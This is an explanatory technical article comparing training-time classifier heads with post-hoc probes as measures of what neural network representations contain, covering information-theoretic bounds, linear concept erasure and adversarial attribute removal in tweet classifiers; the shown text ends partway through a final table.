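# Training-time heads and post-hoc probes as tests of what a neural network's representation contains

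## Representations, heads and probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. The vector of numbers at a chosen intermediate layer is the network's representation of that input. People who build or audit networks often want to know what information a representation contains, for instance whether it separates cats from dogs or reveals the age of a text's author. Thousands of numbers are hard to interpret by inspection, so researchers feed them to a small classifier and measure how well it predicts the property.

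That classifier can be a training-time head or a post-hoc probe. A training-time head is a module trained along with the network, which researchers then use without further training. A post-hoc probe is a new classifier that they fit after training, with the network held fixed. The two can give very different scores for the same property of the same network, and it is then unclear which score describes the representation.

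### One small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as cat and truck. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) studies a small network that classifies these photographs. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, turn the image's 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel) into 4,096 numbers, arranged in a four-by-four grid with 256 at each position. One linear layer then turns these into ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

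The convolutional layers are the encoder, the 4,096 numbers are the representation, and the last layer is the head. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write a network of this shape as

$$f(x) = W\,\varphi(x)$$

where $\varphi$ is the encoder and $W$ holds the head's weights. Here $W$ has ten rows of 4,096 weights, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the representation. Chou and colleagues cut the network at the final linear layer because most architectures have one. The cut can go elsewhere, though, and a head or a probe can just as well take its input from an earlier layer.

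Training starts from random weights. For each photograph, the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities $p$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, which is close to zero when the right class has nearly all the probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. An optimiser moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of photographs, many thousands of times.

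The encoder gets its gradient through the head, so the correction it receives depends on the head's current weights $W$. If $h$ is the representation, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ is a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is $p - y$ at the scores, $(p-y)h^\top$ at the head's weights and $W^\top(p-y)$ at the representation. If a cat photograph gets too little cat probability, the step pushes its representation towards the cat row of $W$ and away from the rows of the classes that got too much. Training fits the head and encoder to each other, and a head that suits one version of an encoder may not suit a later one.

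Freezing a set of weights means the optimiser does not update them. A frozen encoder therefore produces the same 4,096 numbers for the same photograph, however much the classifier on top of the encoder changes.

### Heads that learn alongside the encoder

The head in the CIFAR-10 network is its main classifier. It is trained with cross-entropy loss on the task's labels, and the full gradient reaches the encoder.

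An auxiliary head is an extra classifier partway up the network. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) attached two to the middle layers of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, hoping to get more gradient into the lower layers. Both heads predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main head. They added each head's loss to the total with a weight of 0.3, so the layers below received a reduced gradient from it, and they discarded both heads after training. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) later found that auxiliary heads did not speed up early training and only slightly raised final accuracy. It argued that they act as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting.

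An adversary head predicts an attribute that the designers want to remove from the representation. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses one to predict which of two data sources an input came from, and *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses one to predict the race, gender or age of a tweet's author. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary minimises $L(\text{adv}(h), z)$, while the encoder and main classifier minimise $L(c(h), y) - L(\text{adv}(h), z)$, where $z$ is the unwanted attribute, $c$ is the main classifier and $L$ is cross-entropy. The adversary's gradient reaches the encoder with its sign flipped, a technique called gradient reversal, so each update adjusts the head to predict $z$ better and the encoder to make $z$ harder to predict.

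An online probe also learns during training, usually with ordinary cross-entropy, but a stop-gradient sits between it and the encoder. This operation passes the representation forward unchanged and blocks gradients from flowing back. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which trains its encoder without class labels, uses the stop-gradient to keep the probe's labels from influencing the encoder. Researchers use online probes to monitor the representation during training with little extra computation, and sometimes for the final measurement. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) takes its main accuracies on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from such a probe. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) splits a shuffled training batch in two at regular intervals, trains its probes on one half and tests them on the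 other, so even a training-time head can have a form of held-out test. However, an online probe has to learn while the encoder is still unfinished. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) points out that it learns from "suboptimal representations", and from more heavily distorted images than a later probe usually gets.

The output layer of a language model is a main classifier with a very long list of classes. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, describe it as a single linear map from a hidden state of $D$ numbers to $V$ scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, followed by a softmax. The loss is the cross-entropy on the next token, and its gradient reaches every layer below by passing through this head. Since $D$ is usually far smaller than $V$, at most $D$ independent directions of the gradient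 get through. Godey and Artzi measured a loss of 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm at the head and blame it for slow training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that the loss is harmful. Murugan reduced only the gradient going back into the model, left the head's own update intact, and concluded that the experiments do not establish that the natural bottleneck does damage. The part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden state still trains the head. The head has rows for tokens but none for a property such as "the author is over 35", so one can learn about such a property from the head only through the words that the model produces.

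### Fitting a probe afterwards

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings, fixed vectors that stand for words, to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the idea for image networks at about the same time as several language groups. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier with 1,000 classes, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way.

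Alain and Bengio's paper covers two procedures that later authors distinguish. They trained some probes alongside a network that was still training, behind a stop-gradient. For networks that had finished training, they suggested saving the features and fitting the probes to those. *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) calls the first procedure "online" and the second, which is post-hoc, "offline".

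Belinkov's notation is useful for seeing what goes into a probe's score. A model $f$ learns from an original dataset of inputs and labels $y$. The probe $g$ takes $f_l(x)$, the representation at layer $l$, and predicts a property $z$, learning from a probing dataset of inputs with $z$ labels. The property can be the task's own class or something for which the model never had a label. The score depends on the probe and the model, and on both datasets as well. In practice the work goes like this:

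1. Freeze the encoder. Besides fixing the weights, this means switching the network to evaluation mode, which turns off training-time noise such as dropout (the random zeroing of activations). *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) goes as far as checking that the weights are exactly equal before and after probe training.

2. Store the representations. Each input goes through the encoder once, and the probe then trains on the saved vectors, as in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026). The reason is speed: Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, against 6,000 a second from disk.

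3. Split the data. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits its probe on 80% of the labelled training images, keeps 20% for validation and has a separate test set. None of these labels may change the encoder.

4. Fit the classifier. A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Vh + b)$, with new weights $V$ that start from scratch, and minimises cross-entropy. This is a convex problem, so there are no poor local minima to get stuck in, but real training stops after a finite number of steps, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* therefore fits five probes per encoder from different random seeds.

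5. Test on held-out examples and compare with a baseline, which for ten equally common classes is at least the 10% that guessing would give. If the score is clearly above the baseline, the property is decodable: a classifier from this family can predict it from this representation.

The first step is easy to get wrong. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) examined released code for probing a model of brain recordings and found that the "frozen" encoder was running with dropout on. The probe was also attached to the wrong layer, one used in pretraining to reconstruct the input signal. Although neither mistake changed what the encoder had learned, the choice of layer changed the probe's score by 15.24 points and whether dropout was on changed it by 11.40, with a strong interaction between the two.

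The vocabulary can also mislead, because *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives "head-only training" as another name for linear probing. The name makes sense because a linear probe on the CIFAR-10 network's last representation has the same shape as the network's head, with ten rows of 4,096 weights each. The head could therefore have had any weights that the probe ends up with, so if their outputs differ, the difference comes from how each got its weights.

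| | Training-time head | Post-hoc probe |
|---|---|---|
| When does it learn? | While the encoder is still changing | After training, on a frozen encoder |
| From which data and labels? | The training run's own inputs, often distorted or cropped; labels for the task, the next token or an unwanted attribute | Any labelled set, including the original training data; labels can be new to the network |
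| Can the encoder change in response? | Yes, in the head's favour (main, auxiliary and language-model heads) or against it (adversary head); no for an online probe | No |
| What could failure mean? | The information is missing; or the encoder has moved away from what the head learned; or the head's weights are a bad fit for features that are still there | The information is missing; or its form is beyond this family of classifiers; or the probe had too few examples or poor training |

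Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, warn that when a probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether it extracted structure from the representation or learned the task from whatever useful features it found.

### When the two disagree

Chou and colleagues fit a linear probe on the same training and test split as the model and treat a gap between the two accuracies as a sign that the head makes poor use of what the encoder offers. The CIFAR-10 classifier shows both the normal case and the odd one. Its training was federated: ten clients each trained a copy on their own share of the photographs, and a server averaged the copies' weights, for 100 rounds. When every client had a similar mix of classes, the network's own head reached 68.3% and a new linear probe on the frozen representation 68.5%. When the mixes were very uneven, the head fell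 to 43.1% and the probe only to 64.7%. (The study pruned nearly all of the weights during training, but saw the same pattern in unpruned networks.)

In the uneven case, the head misclassified every cat and deer. The probe's 64.7% accuracy is an average over ten classes, so it alone does not show how well cats can be identified from the representation. Still, the probe recovered most of the lost accuracy without any change to the encoder, and someone who had looked only at the head would have concluded that the network had lost the information needed to recognize cats.

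The mismatch here was a side effect of averaging, but Elazar and Goldberg found one in a system designed to remove information. Their adversary head stayed around chance for nearly all of training, which suggested that the attribute had been removed. A new classifier with the same architecture, on the same data, then predicted the attribute substantially better than chance. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related mismatch in language models, which can represent who wrote a text while their later training changes how they read that information out. These cases raise the question of what a model encodes when the head is at chance and the probe is not.

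## Why a failed classifier does not show that information is absent

A representation can still contain an attribute when an adversary head, or any other classifier, predicts it no better than chance. A few lines of algebra show why.

### What a classifier's loss can prove

Let $Z$ be the representation of a randomly chosen input and $Y$ any label of interest. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation: 1 bit for two equally common classes, about 3.32 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who sees $Z$ and knows the true probability $p(y\mid z)$ of every class. Mutual information is the difference:

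$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$$

In practice nobody knows $p$. A head or a probe supplies its own probabilities $q(y\mid z)$, and what one can measure is its log loss. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid Z)] = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so the loss can never be lower than $H(Y\mid Z)$, and

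$$I(Y;Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid Z)]$$

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use this bound to treat probing as estimating mutual information. For English part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), they estimate $H(Y)$ at 3.61 bits. Their probe on BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its sentence, had a held-out loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A loss of 3.61 bits would have given a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. Either term on the right-hand side of the split can cause a high loss, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

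In the same experiments, Pimentel and colleagues probed fastText embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vector almost certainly holds more information about the tag than the fastText vector, and it cannot hold less as long as it identifies the word. Yet in Turkish the probe did worse on BERT, with a loss of 0.36 bits compared with 0.23 on fastText. The researchers attribute this to the finite training set, which left the probe on BERT further from the true probabilities.

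The bound applies to expected loss on new examples. A classifier can get close to zero loss on its training examples by memorising labels, even random ones, so only a held-out score counts as evidence. The argument also works for accuracy, because if $Z$ and $Y$ were independent, no classifier could have a higher expected accuracy than always guessing the most common class. Held-out accuracy clearly above that level therefore shows that some information is present, while accuracy at that level shows only that this classifier did not extract any.

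### Splitting the excess loss

Call the part of the loss above $H(Y\mid Z)$ the excess. Suppose the head belongs to a family $\mathcal{V}$, say all linear classifiers on the CIFAR-10 network's 4,096 numbers, and let $L_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach. Then

$$\text{loss}(q) - H(Y\mid Z) = \underbrace{\big[L_{\mathcal{V}} - H(Y\mid Z)\big]}_{\text{what the best member misses}} + \underbrace{\big[\text{loss}(q) - L_{\mathcal{V}}\big]}_{\text{how far this head is from the best member}}$$

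Statisticians call the two bracketed terms approximation error and estimation error. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, extend this split to probes on pretrained encoders. In the textbook setting, a classifier falls short of the best member of its family because it learned from a limited sample. A training-time head can also fall short because the encoder was changing while the head learned.

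A post-hoc probe from the same family as the head can outperform it only by coming closer to the best classifier in that family. That classifier's accuracy depends on the frozen representation and the family, which are the same for both. In the federated CIFAR-10 network, the improvement from the head's 43.1% to the probe's 64.7% therefore came from better weights. The probe still fell short of the 68.5% that a probe reached on the evenly trained network, and the scores don't show why. The federated encoder may have lost information or arranged it in a way that suits linear classifiers less well, or its probe may have been further from the best classifier in the family.

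A probe can also do badly because it has too little training data. Dubois and colleagues split the error of 169 pretrained image encoders into components and found that, for the best recent ones, this shortage was the largest. One encoder reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet when its linear probe was trained on all the labels, but 37% with three labelled images per class. Another fell only from 74% to 63%. The second encoder therefore ranked higher with three labels per class and lower with all of them, although neither encoder had changed.

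### A head that points the wrong way

A small example shows how badly a head can do on a representation that has lost nothing. Take two equally common classes, $Y=+1$ and $Y=-1$, whose representations lie around $+u$ and $-u$, where $u$ is a vector of length one:

$$Z = Yu + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A linear head computes the score $w\cdot Z$ and predicts the class by its sign. Let $w$ also have length one and stand at an angle $t$ to $u$. Unit Gaussian noise has variance 1 along every direction, so the score is $Y\cos t$ plus a standard normal variable. Its sign is right with probability

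$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\cos t)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the log loss, let the head give class $+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-2w\cdot z})$, which is exactly the true probability when $w=u$. The mutual information is 0.49 bits at every angle, since turning the head does nothing to $Z$.

| Angle $t$ | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Lower bound on $I(Y;Z)$ (bits) |
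|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84.1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 60° | 69.1% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 50.0% | 1.54 | −0.54 |
| 180° | 15.9% | 3.40 | −2.40 |

At 90 degrees the score is pure noise. The head's accuracy would stay at 50% with any amount of test data, and its loss is higher than the 1 bit of a coin-flip prediction because it bases confident probabilities on that noise. At 180 degrees the head is wrong so reliably that reversing its answers gives 84.1% accuracy. Accuracy well below chance is therefore as good a sign of information as accuracy well above it, even though the bound computed from the head's probabilities is worst at this angle.

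The ideal classifier for these two classes is linear, so the first bracket of the excess is zero. All 1.03 bits of excess at 90 degrees are in the second bracket, and a new linear probe trained on enough examples would remove them.

A head can point that far from $u$ by chance, without an adversary. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between $u$ and a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the accuracy is within about 0.6 points of 50%. Almost every direction is close to useless, and a head has to be fitted to the current encoder to do better.

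A second layout defeats the new linear probe as well. Put four equally common clusters, again with unit noise, at the corners $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(3,-3)$ and $(-3,3)$. The label is "same" for the first two, where the coordinates' signs agree, and "different" for the other two. This is the XOR layout, after the logical operation that asks whether two bits differ. Multiplying the two coordinates and checking the sign of the product gives the right label 99.7% of the time, so nearly the full bit is present. But the best linear classifier under log loss is the one with all weights at zero, which gives each class 50% whatever the input. Here the excess is in the first bracket, and refitting a linear probe cannot reduce it. (A hand-drawn line that cuts off one corner does get about 74% right. Training on log loss has no reason to find it, because that line's confident errors on the opposite corner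 cost more than its successes gain.)

### When everything counts as present

A failed classifier proves little. Mutual information is a more direct measure of what a representation contains, but for many networks its value is known before any experiment and is not very interesting.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentences do, assuming that different sentences always get different representations. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence $S$ can increase the information about a grammatical label $Y$, so $I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \le I(Y;S)$. Under the assumption, some function maps each representation back to its sentence, and applying the inequality to that function gives $I(Y;S) \le I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the same holds for any other encoder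 that never maps two sentences to the same representation.

In 2020, the assumption that each sentence has a unique representation rested on an informal argument. There are only countably many sentences, so it seemed very unlikely that two would share the same real-valued vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current text generators. They showed that with random initial weights and any finite number of gradient steps, two different prompts get different representations at their last token with probability one. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same representation. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from one layer's activations by trying candidate tokens at each position and checking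 which one reproduces the activation there. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure on such a model cannot be due to missing information. That is right for any property that the prompt itself determines. But saying that the model contains this information is a weak claim, because the theorem also holds at initialisation. A transformer with random weights preserves the information in every prompt even though it has learned nothing about language.

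Mutual information also does not measure how the encoder arranges the information it keeps, and that arrangement can determine whether a head or a probe succeeds. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) applied encoders to the top halves of handwritten digits. The encoders were invertible by design, so the mutual information was identical throughout. A linear classifier identified about 85% of the digits from the raw pixels. Under one training objective, the encoder's output was easier to classify linearly than the pixels. When they trained the same architecture to make linear classification hard, a separately trained linear classifier did worse than on the pixels. They add a thought experiment in which an image is stored as a PNG file. The file holds every pixel, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the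 compressed bits than on the pixels.

### Usable information

A claim that a representation "contains information" must therefore specify the kind of classifier that is to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information this way in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their opening example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an analyst without the key cannot use them.

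Their remedy is to restrict the observer to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. The uncertainty that matters is then the lowest expected log loss within the family, with the representation and without it:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

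Here $f[Z]$ is the set of class probabilities that $f$ produces from the representation, and $f[\varnothing]$ is what it produces from no input. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)}_{\text{without the representation}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)}_{\text{with it}}$$

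The definition requires the family $\mathcal{V}$ to include classifiers that ignore their input, as a linear classifier does when its weights are zero. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

The quantity $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)$ is the $L_{\mathcal{V}}$ of the split above. A linear classifier with a bias term can also match the overall class frequencies without any input, so that $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)=H(Y)$. For any head $q$ in such a family this gives

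$$H(Y) - \text{loss}(q) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) \;\le\; I(Y;Z)$$

The gap on the left is how far the head falls short of the best classifier in its family, and the gap on the right is the information that no classifier in the family can extract. In the rotated example, the linearly usable information is 0.49 bits regardless of the head's direction. In the XOR layout, the usable information is zero for linear classifiers and nearly 1 bit for a family that can multiply the coordinates.

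Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information but can add a lot of usable information, and Xu and colleagues see the same effect when a deep network turns pixels into features that a linear classifier can use. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea, arguing that the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another with more computing power. Their example is a strong pseudorandom generator. An observer with limited time and no access to the seed cannot distinguish its output from coin flips.

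Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the definition to comparisons between networks. They note that two representations with the same information about a task can lead to different predictions, because predictions also depend on the head. A head used without retraining is in effect a family with one member. Its score measures how well that one head predicts, which is a narrower matter than linear usability. It therefore makes little sense to treat the two as competing measurements of one quantity.

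This definition requires researchers to choose and state a family of probes for every claim. Pimentel and colleagues would choose the strongest probe available, since it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Others object that a strong probe may learn the task itself instead of showing what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers really care about how easily a property can be extracted, but they doubt that counting a probe's layers measures this adequately.

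### What can establish absence

Classifiers' scores give only lower bounds on mutual information, so they cannot show that it is zero. That requires a separate argument, which sometimes comes from how the data was produced. If someone assigned the labels by tossing coins after the photographs were taken, no representation of the photographs contains any information about the labels, by the data-processing inequality. For most attributes of interest, such as an author's age, no such argument is available, and the realistic goal is to establish a claim about every classifier in a given family.

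*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can beat the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean representation. The paper calls this property linear guardedness.

For cross-entropy, the result follows from the gradient at a linear head's weights, which is the prediction error times the representation. The best constant prediction gives each class $i$ its overall frequency $P(Y=i)$. Averaged over the data, the gradient for that class's weights is then

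$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(Y=i) - \mathbb{1}[Y=i])\,Z\big] = P(Y=i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Z] - \mathbb{E}[Z\mid Y=i]\big)$$

This gradient is zero for every class exactly when all the class means coincide. Because the loss is convex, a zero gradient means that no linear classifier does better, while a nonzero gradient means that a small step against it lowers the loss. For other convex losses, Jensen's inequality shows that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If the means are all equal, a linear classifier can therefore do no better than one that gives the same output for every input.

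The theorem gives opposite results for the two layouts above. The rotated example has class means at $+u$ and $-u$, so some linear classifier must succeed. In the XOR layout, both class means are at the origin, so every linear classifier fails even though the label can be read almost perfectly from the representation.

*LEACE* also gives a formula that makes the class means equal while changing the representations as little as possible. After this edit to BERT representations of short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the information without destroying the representation, since in the worst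 case the information could be encrypted.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limit matters by using the edit to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image encoders' representations of celebrity photographs. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because class means that are equal in one sample are only roughly equal in the next. A small nonlinear network scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so the linear probe's score of 0.5 did not show that the attributes had been erased.

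Without an edit that equalises the means, a claim that information is absent for a family rests on probes, so it depends on the sample and on how well the probes are fitted. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from $N$ examples is, with high probability, within a margin of the truth that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for typical families and is wider for richer ones. The estimate must use the family's best member on the sample. A linear probe's loss is convex, so an analyst can check that the fit is close to the best. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) observe in *Data Checklist* that one cannot count on finding the best member with neural networks. They estimate usable information on held-out data and treat anything below a tolerance, 0.01 bits in their tests, as zero. A well-fitted linear probe that fails on a large sample is therefore decent evidence that little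 information is linearly usable, while a failed deep probe is weaker evidence about its own, much larger family.

A representation that contains no information about an attribute on its own can still reveal it to someone who has other information. He and colleagues give a simple example with two independent fair coins. If the representation records only whether the coins match, it has no mutual information with the second coin, yet anyone who knows the first coin can work out the second. They found a milder version in hospital chest X-rays, where they erased whether the patient had a chest tube, an attribute closely tied to a diagnosis of collapsed lung. They fitted the erasure on the same representations they tested, so the guarantee against linear recovery held. A linear classifier that was also given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups.

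## Heads that the encoder is trained to defeat

LEACE edits a finished representation and provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the chosen attribute. Many designers instead try to remove the attribute while training the encoder, using an adversary head. This method has no such proof, and the adversary's own accuracy is not enough to show that the attribute is gone.

### Gradient reversal and the meaning of chance

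A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets one optimiser train the two against each other. On the forward pass, this layer hands the representation to the adversary unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the designer picks. The adversary's own weights sit above the layer and get the ordinary gradient. The encoder's weights get

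$$\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$$

so a larger $\lambda$ gives removal more weight relative to the main task.

An idealised version of this procedure explains why chance accuracy looks like success. Suppose that after every change to the encoder, the adversary trained until its loss was the lowest that any classifier in its family could reach. The encoder could raise this loss only as far as the entropy of the attribute, and at that point no classifier in the family would beat guessing.

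In practice, the adversary takes only one or a few small steps per batch, so it may be far from the best in its family. The encoder can then raise the adversary's loss without removing information about age. Suppose the adversary predicts "over 35" whenever some coordinate of the representation is positive. The encoder can make that coordinate negative for older authors and positive for younger ones. The adversary's accuracy collapses, but the coordinate reveals age as well as before. *SISER* (2026), a paper on recognising emotion in speech, makes the related criticism that gradient reversal rewards the encoder for poor speaker classification without specifying how the classifier should fail.

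The idealised reading is still common. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) identifies typed keys from their sound and uses gradient reversal to remove differences between keyboards. It argues that the adversary cannot recover the keyboard at equilibrium, and calls this "the operational meaning of keyboard invariance". *LASE* (2026) says the same technique should make a speaker's voice embedding uninformative about which of four languages is being spoken. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) lists several adversarial methods for removing the identity of the person whose brain activity was recorded.

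### The experiment on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tested the reading directly. They wanted a classifier whose decisions did not depend on an author's race, gender or age, and they used two collections of tweets. In the first, other researchers had estimated each author's race from their location and the words in their tweets, so the labels follow dialect closely. The second contained tweets from 436 users, and annotators had determined their age and gender by hand, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Elazar and Goldberg took 166,000 training tweets from the first collection and 160,000 from the second, plus 10,000 from each for development.

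The main tasks had no inherent connection with the attributes. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user, with the emoji or user name removed from the text. The researchers balanced the data so that each label and each attribute split 50-50, which makes the chance level 50% throughout.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector at each word. The final vector was the representation. The main classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and fitted a post-hoc probe, which they call the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary. They trained it on the same tweets and evaluated it on the same development set.

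For race with the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped and then fluctuated around 50%. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data) it was 49.0%. The probe reached 56.0%. With 10,000 independent tweets, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for a gap of seven points. The other combinations behaved similarly:

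| Main task and attribute | Probe, encoder trained without adversary | Probe, encoder trained with adversary | Adversary's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and gender. In the emoji task, the probe's lead over chance on race fell from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender, it fell only from 10.1 to 8.5, even though the adversary's accuracy was half a point from chance. On another 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the probe predicted race with 59.7% accuracy, higher than on the development set.

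Because the two classifiers had the same architecture, the probe's lead came from better weights and not from a richer family.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by widening its hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000. Every wider adversary left the probe slightly more accurate on race in the emoji task. The widest adversary worked best of these for gender, lowering the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, the best had 500 units and gave a probe accuracy of 54.3%. Raising $\lambda$ helped with gender and age but not with race, and at $\lambda = 5$ accuracy on the emoji task itself stayed at 50%.

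Using several adversaries at once, each with its own random starting weights, worked more reliably. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. No setting was best in every case, and none reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

They also ran the race experiment on skewed data, where 80% of one emoji class came from one group and 80% of the other class came from the other group. The probe's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Wider adversaries were clearly less effective here, leaving the probe's accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%.

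### A game with two numbers

A small model shows one way an adversarial classifier can keep training on an attribute that the representation contains and still stay at chance. Let the attribute be $z = +1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the encoder control a single number $a$. The representation is $az + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The adversary controls one number, $w$. It computes the score $w(az + \varepsilon)$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive.

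On average the score points in the right direction by an amount $aw$. Take this as the payoff, which the adversary's updates raise and the encoder's updates lower. The slope of $aw$ is $a$ with respect to $w$ and $w$ with respect to $a$, so with step size $h$ the updates are

$$a \leftarrow a - hw, \qquad w \leftarrow w + ha$$

If the pair is plotted as the point $(a, w)$, each step moves it by $h(-w, a)$, at right angles to the line from the origin. With very small steps, the point therefore circles the origin. It never gets closer to the origin, the equilibrium at which the attribute would be gone.

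The adversary's accuracy is $\Phi(a)$ when $w$ is positive and $\Phi(-a)$ when $w$ is negative, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function again. A new probe on the frozen encoder would get the sign right and score $\Phi(|a|)$. On a circle of radius 1, half a turn looks like this:

| Position on the circle | $a$ | $w$ | Adversary | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 50% (score always zero) | 84.1% |
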